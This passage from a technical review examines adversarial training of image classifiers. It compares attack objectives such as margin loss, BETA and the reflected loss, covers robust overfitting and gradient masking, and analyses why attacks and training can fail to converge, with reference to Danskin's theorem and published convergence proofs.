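Training against the margin attack also made the networks less robust. In the stronger test, they scored 2.0 and 3.2 points lower than the networks trained against cross-entropy. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, since ten runs of the cross-entropy baseline had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. With TRADES as the defender's loss, the drops between the tests were smaller, at 3.2 and 3.6 points, but still the largest among the TRADES networks.

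Gowal and colleagues attribute the drop to gradient masking but don't propose a mechanism. The masking is partial, because the stronger attacks also follow gradients and still found the additional adversarial examples. The comparison did not include a gradient-free attack, so it is unclear whether one would have found more.

Changing the defender's loss can have a similar effect. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. A larger network trained with MART had 71.08% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD but only 60.63% in the stronger test.

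### One attack for each wrong class

Robey and colleagues introduced BETA-AT, which trains networks against BETA, their attack that searches separately for each wrong class. BETA-AT finds the perturbation of each image with the highest margin and updates the parameters using the cross-entropy at that perturbation. Because the attack maximises the margin but training minimises the cross-entropy, Danskin's theorem no longer justifies this update, even if the attack is exact.

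The method requires a lot of computation. With ten classes and ten steps, the attack needs 90 gradient computations per image, compared with 10 for PGD-10. With ImageNet's thousand classes, it would need 9,990. The method also discards eight of the nine perturbations it finds for each CIFAR-10 image. Robey and colleagues describe a smoothed version that trains on all nine and gives more weight to those with higher margins, but they report no accuracies for it.

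They trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracies in percent, first for the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy and then for the last checkpoint. The number after BETA-AT is the number of steps per class. The other three methods used ten-step attacks.

| Training | No attack | PGD-10 | BETA, ten steps | Auto-PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
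| PGD | 83.71 / 83.21 | 46.74 / 39.90 | 43.64 / 40.21 | 44.36 / 42.62 |
| TRADES | 81.64 / 81.42 | 47.85 / 42.31 | 44.31 / 40.97 | 43.34 / 41.33 |
| MART | 78.80 / 77.20 | 49.08 / 41.12 | 44.81 / 41.22 | 45.00 / 42.90 |
| BETA-AT, 5 | 87.02 / 86.67 | 44.02 / 43.22 | 42.62 / 42.61 | 41.44 / 41.02 |
| BETA-AT, 10 | 85.37 / 85.30 | 45.67 / 45.39 | 44.54 / 44.36 | 44.32 / 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 | 82.11 / 81.72 | 49.96 / 48.67 | 46.91 / 45.90 | 45.27 / 45.25 |

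At the best checkpoint, the better attack objective barely improved robustness. Accuracy under Auto-PGD was 44.32% for BETA-AT with ten steps and 44.36% for PGD training, though BETA-AT was 1.7 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images. With twenty steps, BETA-AT was 0.9 points more robust than PGD training, but its attack took 18 times as much computation. With five steps, it was 2.9 points less robust under Auto-PGD, even though its attack took 4.5 times as much computation as PGD-10.

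### Robust overfitting

The last checkpoints differ much more. Robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020, is a decline in robust accuracy on test images while training continues. Robust accuracy typically peaks just after the developer first lowers the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates) and then falls over the following epochs. In Robey and colleagues' PGD run, it peaked just after epoch 100, and accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 6.8 points from the best checkpoint to the last. With ten-step BETA-AT, it fell by 0.3 points.

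The 1.7-point decline for PGD training under Auto-PGD is misleadingly small. The last PGD-trained checkpoint has 42.62% accuracy under Auto-PGD but only 39.90% under PGD-10, so the supposedly stronger attack missed images that the simpler one broke. The lowest accuracy under any of the attacks, including a 40-step PGD attack that the table omits, is a safer measure. By this measure, PGD training fell from 43.64% to 39.45%, TRADES from 43.34% to 40.97% and MART from 44.81% to 41.12%, while ten-step BETA-AT fell only from 44.32% to 44.12%. At the last checkpoint, ten-step BETA-AT has higher accuracy than these three methods under every attack tested except FGSM, the weakest.

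Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of using the wrong surrogate for the attacker. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because BETA-AT both changes the loss and runs nine searches instead of one. A useful control would be nine searches on cross-entropy, each aimed at a different class. Their theoretical argument is also incomplete. It applies to training and test images alike at every epoch, so it does not explain why robustness on test images rises first and declines only after the learning rate drops.

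Other researchers have reduced the problem without changing the attacker's loss. Gowal and colleagues kept a running average of the network's weights and tested the averaged network. Its robust accuracy stayed near the peak for about 25 epochs, and the best checkpoint improved by 1.4 points when training used no extra images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) cites work that traces robust overfitting to hard labels, which assign all the probability to one class. That work replaces them with softer labels that the network generates during training. Gowal and colleagues found no clear benefit from ordinary label smoothing, but they measured only the best checkpoint, where robust overfitting has had little time to develop.

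Early stopping also avoids most of the damage and takes much less compute than BETA-AT, but the developer needs a validation attack that still works when gradients are masked.

### The reflected loss

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, proposed another objective for the attacker and proved that gradient steps on it work for some networks. They consider two classes and write $z$ for the correct logit minus the wrong one, which is the margin loss with its sign reversed. The defender minimises the logistic loss $\ell$, as usual, while the attacker maximises its reflection about the origin:

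$$\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}),\qquad \ell_-(z)=-\ell(-z)=-\log(1+e^{z}).$$

The slope of the logistic loss, $-1/(1+e^{z})$, vanishes when the model is confident and correct, as in the ballot-reading models. The slope of the reflected loss is $-1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is −0.993 at $z=5$ and nearly −1 at $z=20$. It vanishes only when $z$ is far below zero, and by then the attack has succeeded. The reflected loss therefore behaves like the margin loss for confident correct predictions.

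The reflected loss is a lower bound on the 0-1 loss, which is what Robey and colleagues recommend the attacker use. It is always negative, so it is uninformative as a bound, but a value above $-\ln 2$ means that the model has made a mistake. With two classes, $\ell$ and $\ell_-$ both fall as $z$ rises, so the same perturbation maximises both, but gradient steps reach it faster with $\ell_-$.

The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of any width. The hidden units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small positive slope instead of setting them to zero. Training adjusts only the hidden layer, and the attacker's budget $\epsilon$ is a straight-line distance. Let $q(\delta)$ be the probability that the model gives the wrong class after the perturbation $\delta$. If some perturbation $\delta^*$ causes an error by a sufficiently large margin, then $T$ steps of PGD with a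 small enough step size $\eta$ find a perturbation $\hat\delta$ with

$$q(\delta^*) \;\le\; 2\,q(\hat\delta) + \frac{4\epsilon^2}{\eta T}.$$

This inequality is strong enough for training. If the wrong class has a very low probability at the point PGD finds after many steps, no perturbation in the budget can cause an error by the required margin. But the inequality does not guarantee that PGD causes an error. The wrong class could have a probability of 0.6 at $\delta^*$ but only 0.3 at $\hat\delta$, where the prediction is still correct.

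The second theorem covers training as a whole and assumes that a straight boundary separates the two classes by a margin $\gamma$ larger than $\epsilon$. Under this assumption, some network produced during training has a low rate of large-margin errors on new data under the worst attack. The required number of parameter updates grows in proportion to $1/(\gamma-\epsilon)^2$. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that such data do not need a neural network, since a linear classifier would be robust. The theorem does not cover errors by very small margins unless the network itself is linear.

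One step of the proof shows that training reaches a low loss on the attacked images for any attack that stays within the budget, including one that changes nothing. A low training loss is therefore evidence of robustness only if something connects the attack to the true worst case, as the first theorem does in this proof. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) does not establish such a connection. It proves that a wide enough network trained against PGD will end up resisting PGD, but a network that masks its gradients from PGD also resists it.

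### Tests of the reflected loss

Mianjy and Arora first tested the reflected loss on the handwritten digits 0 and 1, using networks with 100 hidden units and averaging over ten runs. These are the error rates of an undefended network, in percent:

| Attack | Ordinary loss | Reflected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| Several signed gradient steps | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| PGD, largest change per pixel | 3.3 | 28.6 |
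| PGD, straight-line distance | 0.3 | 25.6 |

The first two rows match the formulas. The gradients of the two losses differ only by a positive factor, so they have the same sign at every pixel, and an attack that uses only the signs takes the same steps under both losses. The straight-line attack uses the size of the gradient, which is tiny for a confident network under the ordinary loss. The third row suggests that this version of PGD did not take signs either. For the signed PGD described at the start, reflecting the loss would help only against rounding.

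The reflected loss also improved training. Under the reflected straight-line attack, the error rate was 25.6% for the undefended network, 3.4% for a network trained against the ordinary version of the attack, and 0.8% for one trained against the reflected version. Training against the ordinary version thus gave most of the improvement, even though that version hardly works on the undefended network. A likely reason is that the network is not yet confident early in training, so the attack still has a usable gradient.

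The benefit disappeared on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, there are several wrong classes to favour, so Mianjy and Arora targeted the most probable one. They trained networks with four budgets and four numbers of attack steps, and in all 16 settings the two losses gave robust accuracies within about 0.6 points of each other. For example, with a training budget of 8/255 and 16 steps, robust accuracy was 48.92% for the ordinary loss and 48.79% for the reflected one. They tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts but did not run AutoAttack, so the comparison could have missed masking of the kind Gowal and colleagues found.

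### One margin or nine

The results of Gowal and colleagues and Robey and colleagues appear to conflict, since one group found that training against the margin causes masking and the other recommends it. Their experiments differ in several ways:

| | Gowal and colleagues | Robey and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong classes attacked | the strongest at each step | all nine |
| Attack gradients per image | 10 | 45, 90 or 180 |
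| Network | wide ResNet, 36 million parameters | ResNet-18 |
| Checkpoints reported | best | best and last |
| Strongest tests | Auto-PGD with two losses, multi-targeted attack | Auto-PGD, ten-step BETA |

The number of classes attacked is the most promising explanation. An example from Mianjy and Arora shows how an attack on the strongest wrong class can fail. A linear classifier has the logits $(2x_1,\; x_1,\; 10x_2)$, the input is $(1, 0)$ and class 1 is correct. The attacker may move the input by a straight-line distance of up to 0.3. The logits start at 2, 1 and 0, so class 2 is the strongest wrong class. Its logit is always half that of class 1, so it can be the larger of the two only if $x_1$ is negative, which would require moving the input by more than 0.3. But moving the input to $(1, 0.3)$ raises the logit of class 3 to 3, while that of class 1 stays at 2.

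A single-margin attack that starts from the original input targets only class 2. It lowers $x_1$ and stops at $(0.7, 0)$, where the logits are 1.4, 0.7 and 0. If the starting points are spread evenly over the budget, only about a third lead the attack to class 3. BETA targets class 3 separately and finds the error.

Cross-entropy finds it too. Its gradient at the original input is about $(-0.42, 0.90)$, because class 3 responds ten times as strongly to a change in $x_2$, even though its probability is only 9%. A step of length 0.3 in this direction gives logits of about 1.74, 0.87 and 2.71. The sum over all wrong classes caused cross-entropy to miss the error in the earlier three-class example, but here it leads to class 3.

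Training against the single margin might produce this situation. A network could keep a harmless class in second place around each image, so that the attack would target that class even when it could succeed with another. Attacking every class would prevent this, and using cross-entropy would partly prevent it. That would explain why Gowal and colleagues saw more masking with the margin than with cross-entropy, and why BETA-AT might avoid it, but neither group tested this explanation.

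BETA-AT also searches much more thoroughly for adversarial examples, which could reduce masking by itself. When Gowal and colleagues varied the number of attack steps in adversarial training with cross-entropy, robust accuracy rose from 47.91% with four steps to 50.80% with ten and 51.31% with sixteen. The gain from ten to sixteen steps was small, so a more thorough search alone is a less convincing explanation.

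It is also possible that BETA-AT causes masking and the tests missed it. Robey and colleagues ran AutoAttack on other people's published models, but not on the networks they trained. The available figures give slight cause for concern, because at the best checkpoint all three BETA-AT networks were more accurate under BETA, the attack used in their training, than under Auto-PGD. The difference was 0.2 points with ten steps and 1.6 with twenty. Networks trained with PGD or MART were more accurate under Auto-PGD than under BETA.

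These differences are small, but so are the differences between the methods. In Gowal and colleagues' experiment without extra images, the margin-trained network lost 2.9 points more between the two tests than the one trained against cross-entropy. A further loss of that size would put ten-step BETA-AT clearly behind PGD training, TRADES and MART at their best checkpoints. Robey's (2024) dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, includes the BETA-AT paper as a chapter, so it isn't an independent replication. Running AutoAttack on the best and last checkpoints of BETA-AT, alongside a network trained against the single margin, would test for gradient masking and check the claim about robust overfitting.

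## Why the attack or the training may fail to converge

A better attack objective is useful only if the attack comes close to maximizing it. PGD can stall far from a maximum, and the usual signs of convergence do not always reveal this. Even when the attack is perfect, the training update computed from it can raise the worst-case loss.

### Measuring how far an attack has converged

When the loss levels off during an attack, the attack may have reached a maximum, or its step size may be wrong. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a more direct measure, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, taken at the perturbed image $x+\delta$. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget,

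$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \delta\cdot g.$$

The first term is the inner product of $g$ with the perturbation that moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. The second is the inner product of $g$ with the perturbation the attack has found. FOSC is therefore the largest further increase in the loss within the budget, under a linear approximation at the current point, and it is never negative.

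Suppose an image has two pixels and the gradient at the current point is $(2,-1)$, so that $\|g\|_1 = 3$. The perturbation $(\epsilon,-\epsilon)$ has an inner product of $3\epsilon$ with the gradient, so FOSC is 0 because both pixels are at the limit in the right direction. The perturbation $(\epsilon,\epsilon)$ has an inner product of $\epsilon$, so FOSC is $2\epsilon$ because the second pixel is at the wrong end of its range.

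FOSC is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it cannot detect the saturation that stopped PGD on the ballot-reading models. It is misleading even when the gradient is small but nonzero. For example, if a two-class model has a margin gradient of $(2,-1)$ and a logit gap of 20, the misdirected perturbation $(\epsilon,\epsilon)$ has a FOSC of about $4\times10^{-9}\,\epsilon$ for cross-entropy, so a user would conclude that the attack had converged almost perfectly.

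*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang et al., 2023) gives an example in which such a point stops both the attack and the training. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and outputs $\max(\theta x, 0)$. The only training example has input 0 and target 0, and the attacker may move the input by up to 1. With squared loss and $\theta=1$, the worst case is an input of 1, where the loss is 1. At the original input, the loss and its gradient with respect to the input are both zero, so PGD stays there with a FOSC of zero. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ is also zero there, so training stops. At the true maximum, that gradient would be 2 and would push $\theta$ down. A random start helps only half the time, because the loss is flat for every negative input.

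Even when the gradient has not vanished, a FOSC of zero shows only that the attack cannot improve locally. In the three-class example of Robey and colleagues, the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy has a FOSC of zero under the corresponding $\ell_2$ formula, but it does not cause the misclassification that another allowed perturbation would.

Another diagnostic, step-wise gradient cosine similarity (SGCS), is the average cosine between the gradients that an attack computes at its different steps. It is near 1 when the gradient keeps pointing the same way throughout the attack, and near 0 when each gradient gives little information about the next, as on a sharply curved loss. Multiplying the loss by a constant changes FOSC but not SGCS, though the cosine is undefined when a gradient is zero. The two measures are useful together for studying TRADES because FOSC suddenly spikes in some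 TRADES training runs.

Even standard evaluations often stop before the attack converges. Liang and colleagues ran Auto-PGD for 500 steps on CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 steps on images from a subset of ImageNet. The step with the highest loss varied widely from image to image and often came after AutoAttack's default step limit. However, a higher loss does not necessarily mean that more images are misclassified. For instance, the thirty-step attacks of Robey and colleagues nearly matched AutoAttack.

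### Weak attacks early in training

Wang and colleagues used FOSC to study how well the attack needs to converge at different stages of training. They first checked that FOSC reflects the strength of an attack. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 against PGD-10, attacked the test images in the same way and sorted the attacked images into twenty groups by FOSC. The groups with lower FOSC had higher losses and lower accuracy. They also trained networks with different attack step sizes. The most robust networks had FOSC values closest to zero, while the loss distribution was almost the same for all the networks.

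FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. Wang and colleagues concluded that PGD solves the inner maximisation easily at first and that the network overfits to these strong early examples. But a barely trained network may have small gradients, which also lower FOSC, and their comparison does not show which explanation is right.

Their next experiment does not depend on this interpretation. They replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, and the finished network was more robust than one trained on PGD throughout. The attack also converged better late in training. The share of examples with a FOSC below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%.

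They turned this into a method called dynamic training. The program stops the attack on each image as soon as its FOSC falls below a threshold, which decreases from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 epochs. Wang and colleagues compared it with the published results of Mądry and colleagues and with curriculum training, which gradually increases the number of attack steps. These are the accuracies of wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, in percent:

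| Attack | Standard (PGD) training | Curriculum training | Dynamic training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.3 | 77.43 | 85.03 |
| FGSM | 56.1 | 57.17 | 63.53 |
| PGD-20 | 45.8 | 46.06 | 48.70 |
| PGD on the margin loss | 46.8 | 42.28 | 47.27 |

Dynamic training gains 7.4 points under FGSM, 2.9 under PGD-20 and only 0.5 under the margin attack. Curriculum training looks slightly better than standard training under PGD-20 but is 4.5 points worse under the margin attack. Gradient masking therefore probably explains part of the apparent gain. These tests also predate AutoAttack. The results are good evidence that strong attacks are unnecessary early in training, but they only weakly support the claim that avoiding them makes the finished model more robust.

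### Danskin's theorem

Suppose now that the attack always finds the exact maximum. Write $L(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss on one image and $\Phi(\theta)=\max_\delta L(\theta,\delta)$ for its worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem requires a closed and bounded set of perturbations and a loss whose value and parameter gradient are continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. If the parameters then move in a direction $d$, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

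$$\Phi'(\theta; d) = \max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} d\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta),$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, $\Phi$ is differentiable and its gradient is the gradient of $L$ at that perturbation. This is the formula that papers usually quote. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), for example, writes it with a single maximiser and warns only that PGD does not find it exactly.

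Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that the gradient at any inner maximiser gives a descent direction. This can fail when more than one perturbation attains the maximum. Suppose two do, with parameter gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-2,1)$. If the attack returns the first, training moves the parameters in the direction $(-1,0)$. The loss at the first perturbation then falls at rate 1, but the loss at the second rises at rate $(-1,0)\cdot(-2,1) = 2$. The worst-case loss therefore also rises at rate 2, and a smaller learning rate does not prevent the increase.

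The theorem works differently for a minimum, which may be why the error is easy to make. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) applies it to the lowest loss over a set of inputs. The formula then contains a minimum instead of a maximum, so a step against the gradient at any one minimiser reduces the lowest loss, provided that gradient is not zero.

In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), Latorre and colleagues identified the flaw in adversarial training. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), they attribute it to relying on a single adversarial example per input. Their method, Danskin's Descent Direction, collects several adversarial examples and searches for the combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent.

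In the example with two gradients, a step against their equal average moves the parameters in the direction $(0.5,-0.5)$, which raises the loss at the first perturbation at rate 0.5. The best combination gives the first gradient a weight of 0.7 and the second a weight of 0.3, which yields $(0.1, 0.3)$. A step against this combination lowers both losses at the same rate.

Ordinary training may find this balance by itself over many steps. Suppose both losses are linear in the parameters, and each update is a step of size 1 against the gradient of whichever loss is currently higher. The changes in the two losses since the start are then:

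| Update | Loss at the first perturbation | Loss at the second | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 7 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

By the tenth update, training has used the first gradient seven times and the second three times, the same proportions as in the best combination. A rise in the worst-case loss after one update therefore doesn't prove that training has failed. This kind of method is known to converge for losses that are convex in the parameters if the steps shrink suitably, but there is no such guarantee for neural networks.

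Exact ties are rare, but a near-tie has the same effect if the step is large enough. If the second loss starts lower than the first by $h$, any step longer than $h/2$ in the direction $(-1,0)$ raises the worst-case loss. Near-ties are common. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times on the same image, it reached maxima that had nearly equal losses but were about as far apart as random points in the budget. They did not measure how strongly the corresponding parameter gradients conflict.

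### Different losses for the attacker and the defender

Danskin's theorem also assumes that the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. If the attacker maximises $L_a$ and the defender minimises $L_d$, the best perturbation $\delta^*(\theta)$ depends on the parameters through $L_a$. Where that perturbation varies smoothly, the full derivative of the defender's loss is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,L_d(\theta,\delta^*(\theta)) = \nabla_\theta L_d + \Big(\frac{\partial\delta^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta L_d .$$

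The usual update keeps the first term and drops the second, which accounts for how the perturbation changes with the parameters. If the attack and the training use the same loss, the second term is zero, because a small movement away from a maximum, or along the edge of the budget if the maximum lies there, does not change the loss to first order. If they use different losses, the second term can be large enough to reverse the direction of the update.

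For instance, suppose the best perturbation is $\delta^*=\theta$ and the defender's loss is $3\delta-\theta$. With the perturbation held fixed, raising $\theta$ lowers the loss at rate 1. But the next attack raises $\delta$ by the same amount as $\theta$, so the loss after the attack is $2\theta$, which rises at rate 2. Gowal and colleagues and Robey and colleagues trained against a margin attack while minimising cross-entropy, which omits the effect of the model's parameters on the perturbation.

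With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the omission may matter less than this example suggests. A pixel that the attack has moved to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ usually stays there when the parameters change slightly, so it contributes nothing to the missing term. But if the pixel switches sides, it jumps by $2\epsilon$.

### A linear game that goes round in circles

Such jumps can prevent training from converging even when both sides use the same loss and the attack is exact. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proved this for a linear classifier. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Given the label, the features are independent and feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$. The defender chooses weights $w$ to minimise the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x)$, plus a penalty on large weights. The attacker may change each feature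 by up to $\epsilon$.

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation is $\delta=-y\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\epsilon$, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its relation to the label. They treat adversarial training as a game in which each side in turn makes its best response to the other's last move, so the defender refits the weights completely after every attack.

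Consider a feature with $\mu=0.01$ and a budget of 0.02. If its weight starts out positive, the game proceeds as follows for inputs with the label $+1$:

| Round | Weight before the attack | Change by the attacker | Average after the attack | Weight after refitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | negative |
| 2 | negative | +0.02 | +0.03 | positive |
| 3 | positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | negative |

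In every round, the defender learns a rule that fits the last attack, and the next attack reverses it. Balcan and colleagues proved that the weights never converge if the attacker's budget is more than twice the average of each non-robust feature, there are enough such features, and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

A robust solution still exists. If the attacker changes the feature by only $-0.01y$, its average becomes zero for both labels, and the defender's best weight for it is zero. With a weight of zero, no other perturbation of that feature does more damage, so neither side can gain by changing its move, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. Every equilibrium of the game has the same weights, with zero for each non-robust feature. The best-response attack never produces this perturbation because it always uses the whole budget on any feature with a nonzero weight.

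To test this, Balcan and colleagues generated data with one robust feature, which matches the label 70% of the time, and 2,000 weak features with an average of $0.01y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01. Together the weak features identify the label almost perfectly, but a budget of 0.02 is enough to reverse them all. Adversarial training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% robust accuracy. When they instead put the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimised it directly, both accuracies were 70%, as expected from a classifier that uses only the robust feature. The robust accuracies are exact, because the distance from a point to a linear decision boundary is easy to calculate.

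Another experiment used linear classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, with a perturbation budget of 64/255 and five parameter updates per attack. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 20% for adversarial training and 80% for the direct method.

The number of updates per attack turned out to be crucial. With one update, the two methods were about equally robust, which Balcan and colleagues found surprising. With two, adversarial training lost about 10 points, and with three almost 20. Danskin's theorem explains the result for one update. Wherever the hinge loss is above zero, its derivative with respect to weight $j$ at the attacked input is

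$$-y x_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j),$$

and the direct method has exactly the same derivative at that point. The methods diverge only when the defender takes further steps on the old perturbation after some of the weights have changed sign.

Adversarial training of neural networks normally updates the model once per attack, so the cycle is a poor description of ordinary practice. In the game, single small updates would push a non-robust feature's weight back towards zero, whether it was positive or negative. The cycle is more relevant to methods that update the model several times on the same adversarial examples.

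### Large budgets

In this game, a larger budget makes more features non-robust. Once the budget exceeds every $|\mu_i|$, the equilibrium weights are all zero, and the classifier gives the same answer for every input. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for linear classifiers with three or more classes and cross-entropy loss. Above some budget, setting all the weights to zero minimizes the worst-case loss.

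Their simplest illustration has one input, $x=1$, and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$, which falls as $\theta$ becomes more negative. When the attacker may change $x$ by up to $\epsilon$, the worst-case loss is $\log(1+e^{\theta+\epsilon|\theta|})$. This function has a kink at $\theta=0$, where its slope jumps by $\epsilon$:

| Budget | Slope just below zero | Slope just above zero | Best value of $\theta$ |
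| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | as negative as possible |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | as negative as possible |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

With a budget of 0.6, training moves in the right direction, but at less than half the usual speed when it starts just below zero. With a budget of 1.2, the best parameter is at the kink. The gradient doesn't shrink as the parameter approaches the kink, so updates of a fixed size keep jumping across it.

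Liu and colleagues call the second effect gradient scattering. They showed that, for general models, the gradients of the worst-case loss at two nearby parameter settings can differ by up to $2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$, however close the settings are. The constant $L_{\theta x}$ measures how fast the parameter gradient changes with the input. They then bounded how often large gradients can occur in a long training run. For instance, the probability of a gradient norm above $4\epsilon L_{\theta x}$ is less than one third. This is an upper limit, so it does not prove that large gradients occur.

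Their measurements on CIFAR-10 show both effects. They trained ResNet-18 networks with budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. During the first 2,000 updates, networks with larger budgets had smaller gradients, moved less from their initial parameters and reduced their training error more slowly. During the last 2,000 updates, the gradient was almost zero without an attack and grew with the budget, so the parameters of the networks trained with attacks were still changing at the end.

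For narrow networks, a large perturbation budget can stop training altogether. No perturbation can change an output that doesn't depend on the input, so adversarial training favours ReLU units that always output zero. If every unit in a layer outputs zero on all training images, the earlier layers no longer receive a gradient and the network's output is constant. This is a likely reason the small networks of Mądry and colleagues predicted one class for everything.

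To address this, Liu and colleagues start with a small perturbation budget and vary it in cycles. They report higher robust accuracy than standard adversarial training without extra computation, and less sensitivity to the learning rate.

Another remedy is to soften the attack near the kink. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, multiplied each perturbation by

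$$\frac{\|g\|}{\sqrt{\|g\|^2+\xi^2}},$$

where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the input and $\xi$ is a small constant. The factor is close to 1 for large gradients and goes to zero with the gradient, so the perturbation no longer jumps. In a linear regression with ten inputs and an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, the training loss fluctuated under the ordinary attack and fell steadily under the softened one. But the budget in this simulation was so large that the best possible model predicts zero for every input. By Xing and colleagues' formula for the worst-case loss, that is already the case above a budget of about 1.2. Smoother convergence therefore led only to a useless model.

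### Random labels

Training can also fail at the standard budget if the labels are hard to fit. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, first with the true labels and then with every label replaced by a random one. With the true labels, both standard PGD training and TRADES reached almost 100% accuracy on the attacked training images. With random labels, TRADES still did, but PGD training failed to converge. Changing the network, the optimiser, the number of attack steps or the budget did not help.

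TRADES succeeded, which suggests that the network had enough capacity to fit the attacked images. But Dong and colleagues measured the fit with PGD-10, so some of the apparent fit could be due to gradient masking.

Unstable gradients are a proposed explanation for why TRADES can converge on random labels when PGD training does not. In TRADES, the cross-entropy on clean images dominates the loss at first, and for about 25 epochs only the accuracy on those images rises. The network then learns to resist the attacks. PGD training has no separate clean term, so it must fit the random labels on inputs that change with every update.

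Dong and colleagues proved a bound with the same $2\epsilon$ term that Liu and colleagues found. They also moved the weights of a freshly initialised network slightly in a random direction and recomputed the attack. The gradient changed abruptly for PGD training but much more smoothly for TRADES.

Their most informative experiment combined the clean and the attacked loss:

$$(1-\gamma)\,L(\theta,x,y)+\gamma\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

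They gradually raised $\gamma$ from 0 to 1, and training on random labels converged. The objective at $\gamma=1$ is the ordinary objective of PGD training, so a solution existed, but training could not reach it from a random start. Dynamic training and Liu and colleagues' cyclic budgets also start with an easier problem.

### What the convergence proofs bound

Convergence proofs for adversarial training rule out these failures by assumption, or else they bound a different loss. Wang and colleagues proved that the gradient of the worst-case loss becomes small, on average over training, if the attack keeps FOSC below a fixed level $\kappa$. As the number of updates grows, the average squared gradient norm falls to at most

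$$\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\kappa}{\mu}.$$

The constant $\mu$ comes from assuming that the loss is strongly concave in the input, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere in the budget. Such a loss has a single maximum and no flat regions, so a low FOSC means that the attack is close to that maximum. By excluding ties, saturated gradients and misleading local maxima, the assumption excludes gradient masking. A small gradient also does not guarantee a small loss, since training can stop at a constant classifier.

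*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* makes no such assumption about the input. It covers ReLU networks of any depth and any attack $A$ that stays within the budget. If the network is wide enough and the parameters stay close to their initial values, training reaches some $\theta_t$ with

$$L_A(\theta_t)\;\le\;\min_{\theta}\,L_*(\theta)+\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a chosen tolerance and the minimum is over the parameters in that neighbourhood. On the right, $L_*$ is the true worst-case loss. The loss on the left, $L_A$, is the loss under the attack used in training.

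The proof shows why the two sides differ. Near its initial values, a very wide network is almost linear in its parameters, so its loss is almost convex in them for any fixed perturbation. Gradient descent on a sequence of convex losses does nearly as well on average as the best fixed parameters, even if an opponent chooses the sequence. The loss of those fixed parameters never exceeds their worst-case loss, whatever perturbations the attack returns. None of these steps requires a strong attack, so the theorem holds even for an attack that changes nothing. If the attack is exact, $L_A$ equals $L_*$ and the theorem guarantees robustness on the training data, but with PGD it guarantees only a low loss under PGD.

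The theorem also requires networks far wider than those used in practice. The required width grows with the sixteenth power of the number of layers and with $1/\tau^7$. Ignoring constants, a ten-layer network with a tolerance of $\tau = 0.1$ would need about $10^{23}$ units per layer.

This gap probably explains why the theorem appears to conflict with the random-label experiment. The theorem allows any labels, as long as the perturbation budgets of differently labelled images do not overlap, so a wide enough network should be able to fit random labels under PGD training. Training failed on Dong and colleagues' wide ResNet, which was far too narrow for the theorem to apply.

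## Attacks that maximise a distance between outputs: logit pairing and TRADES

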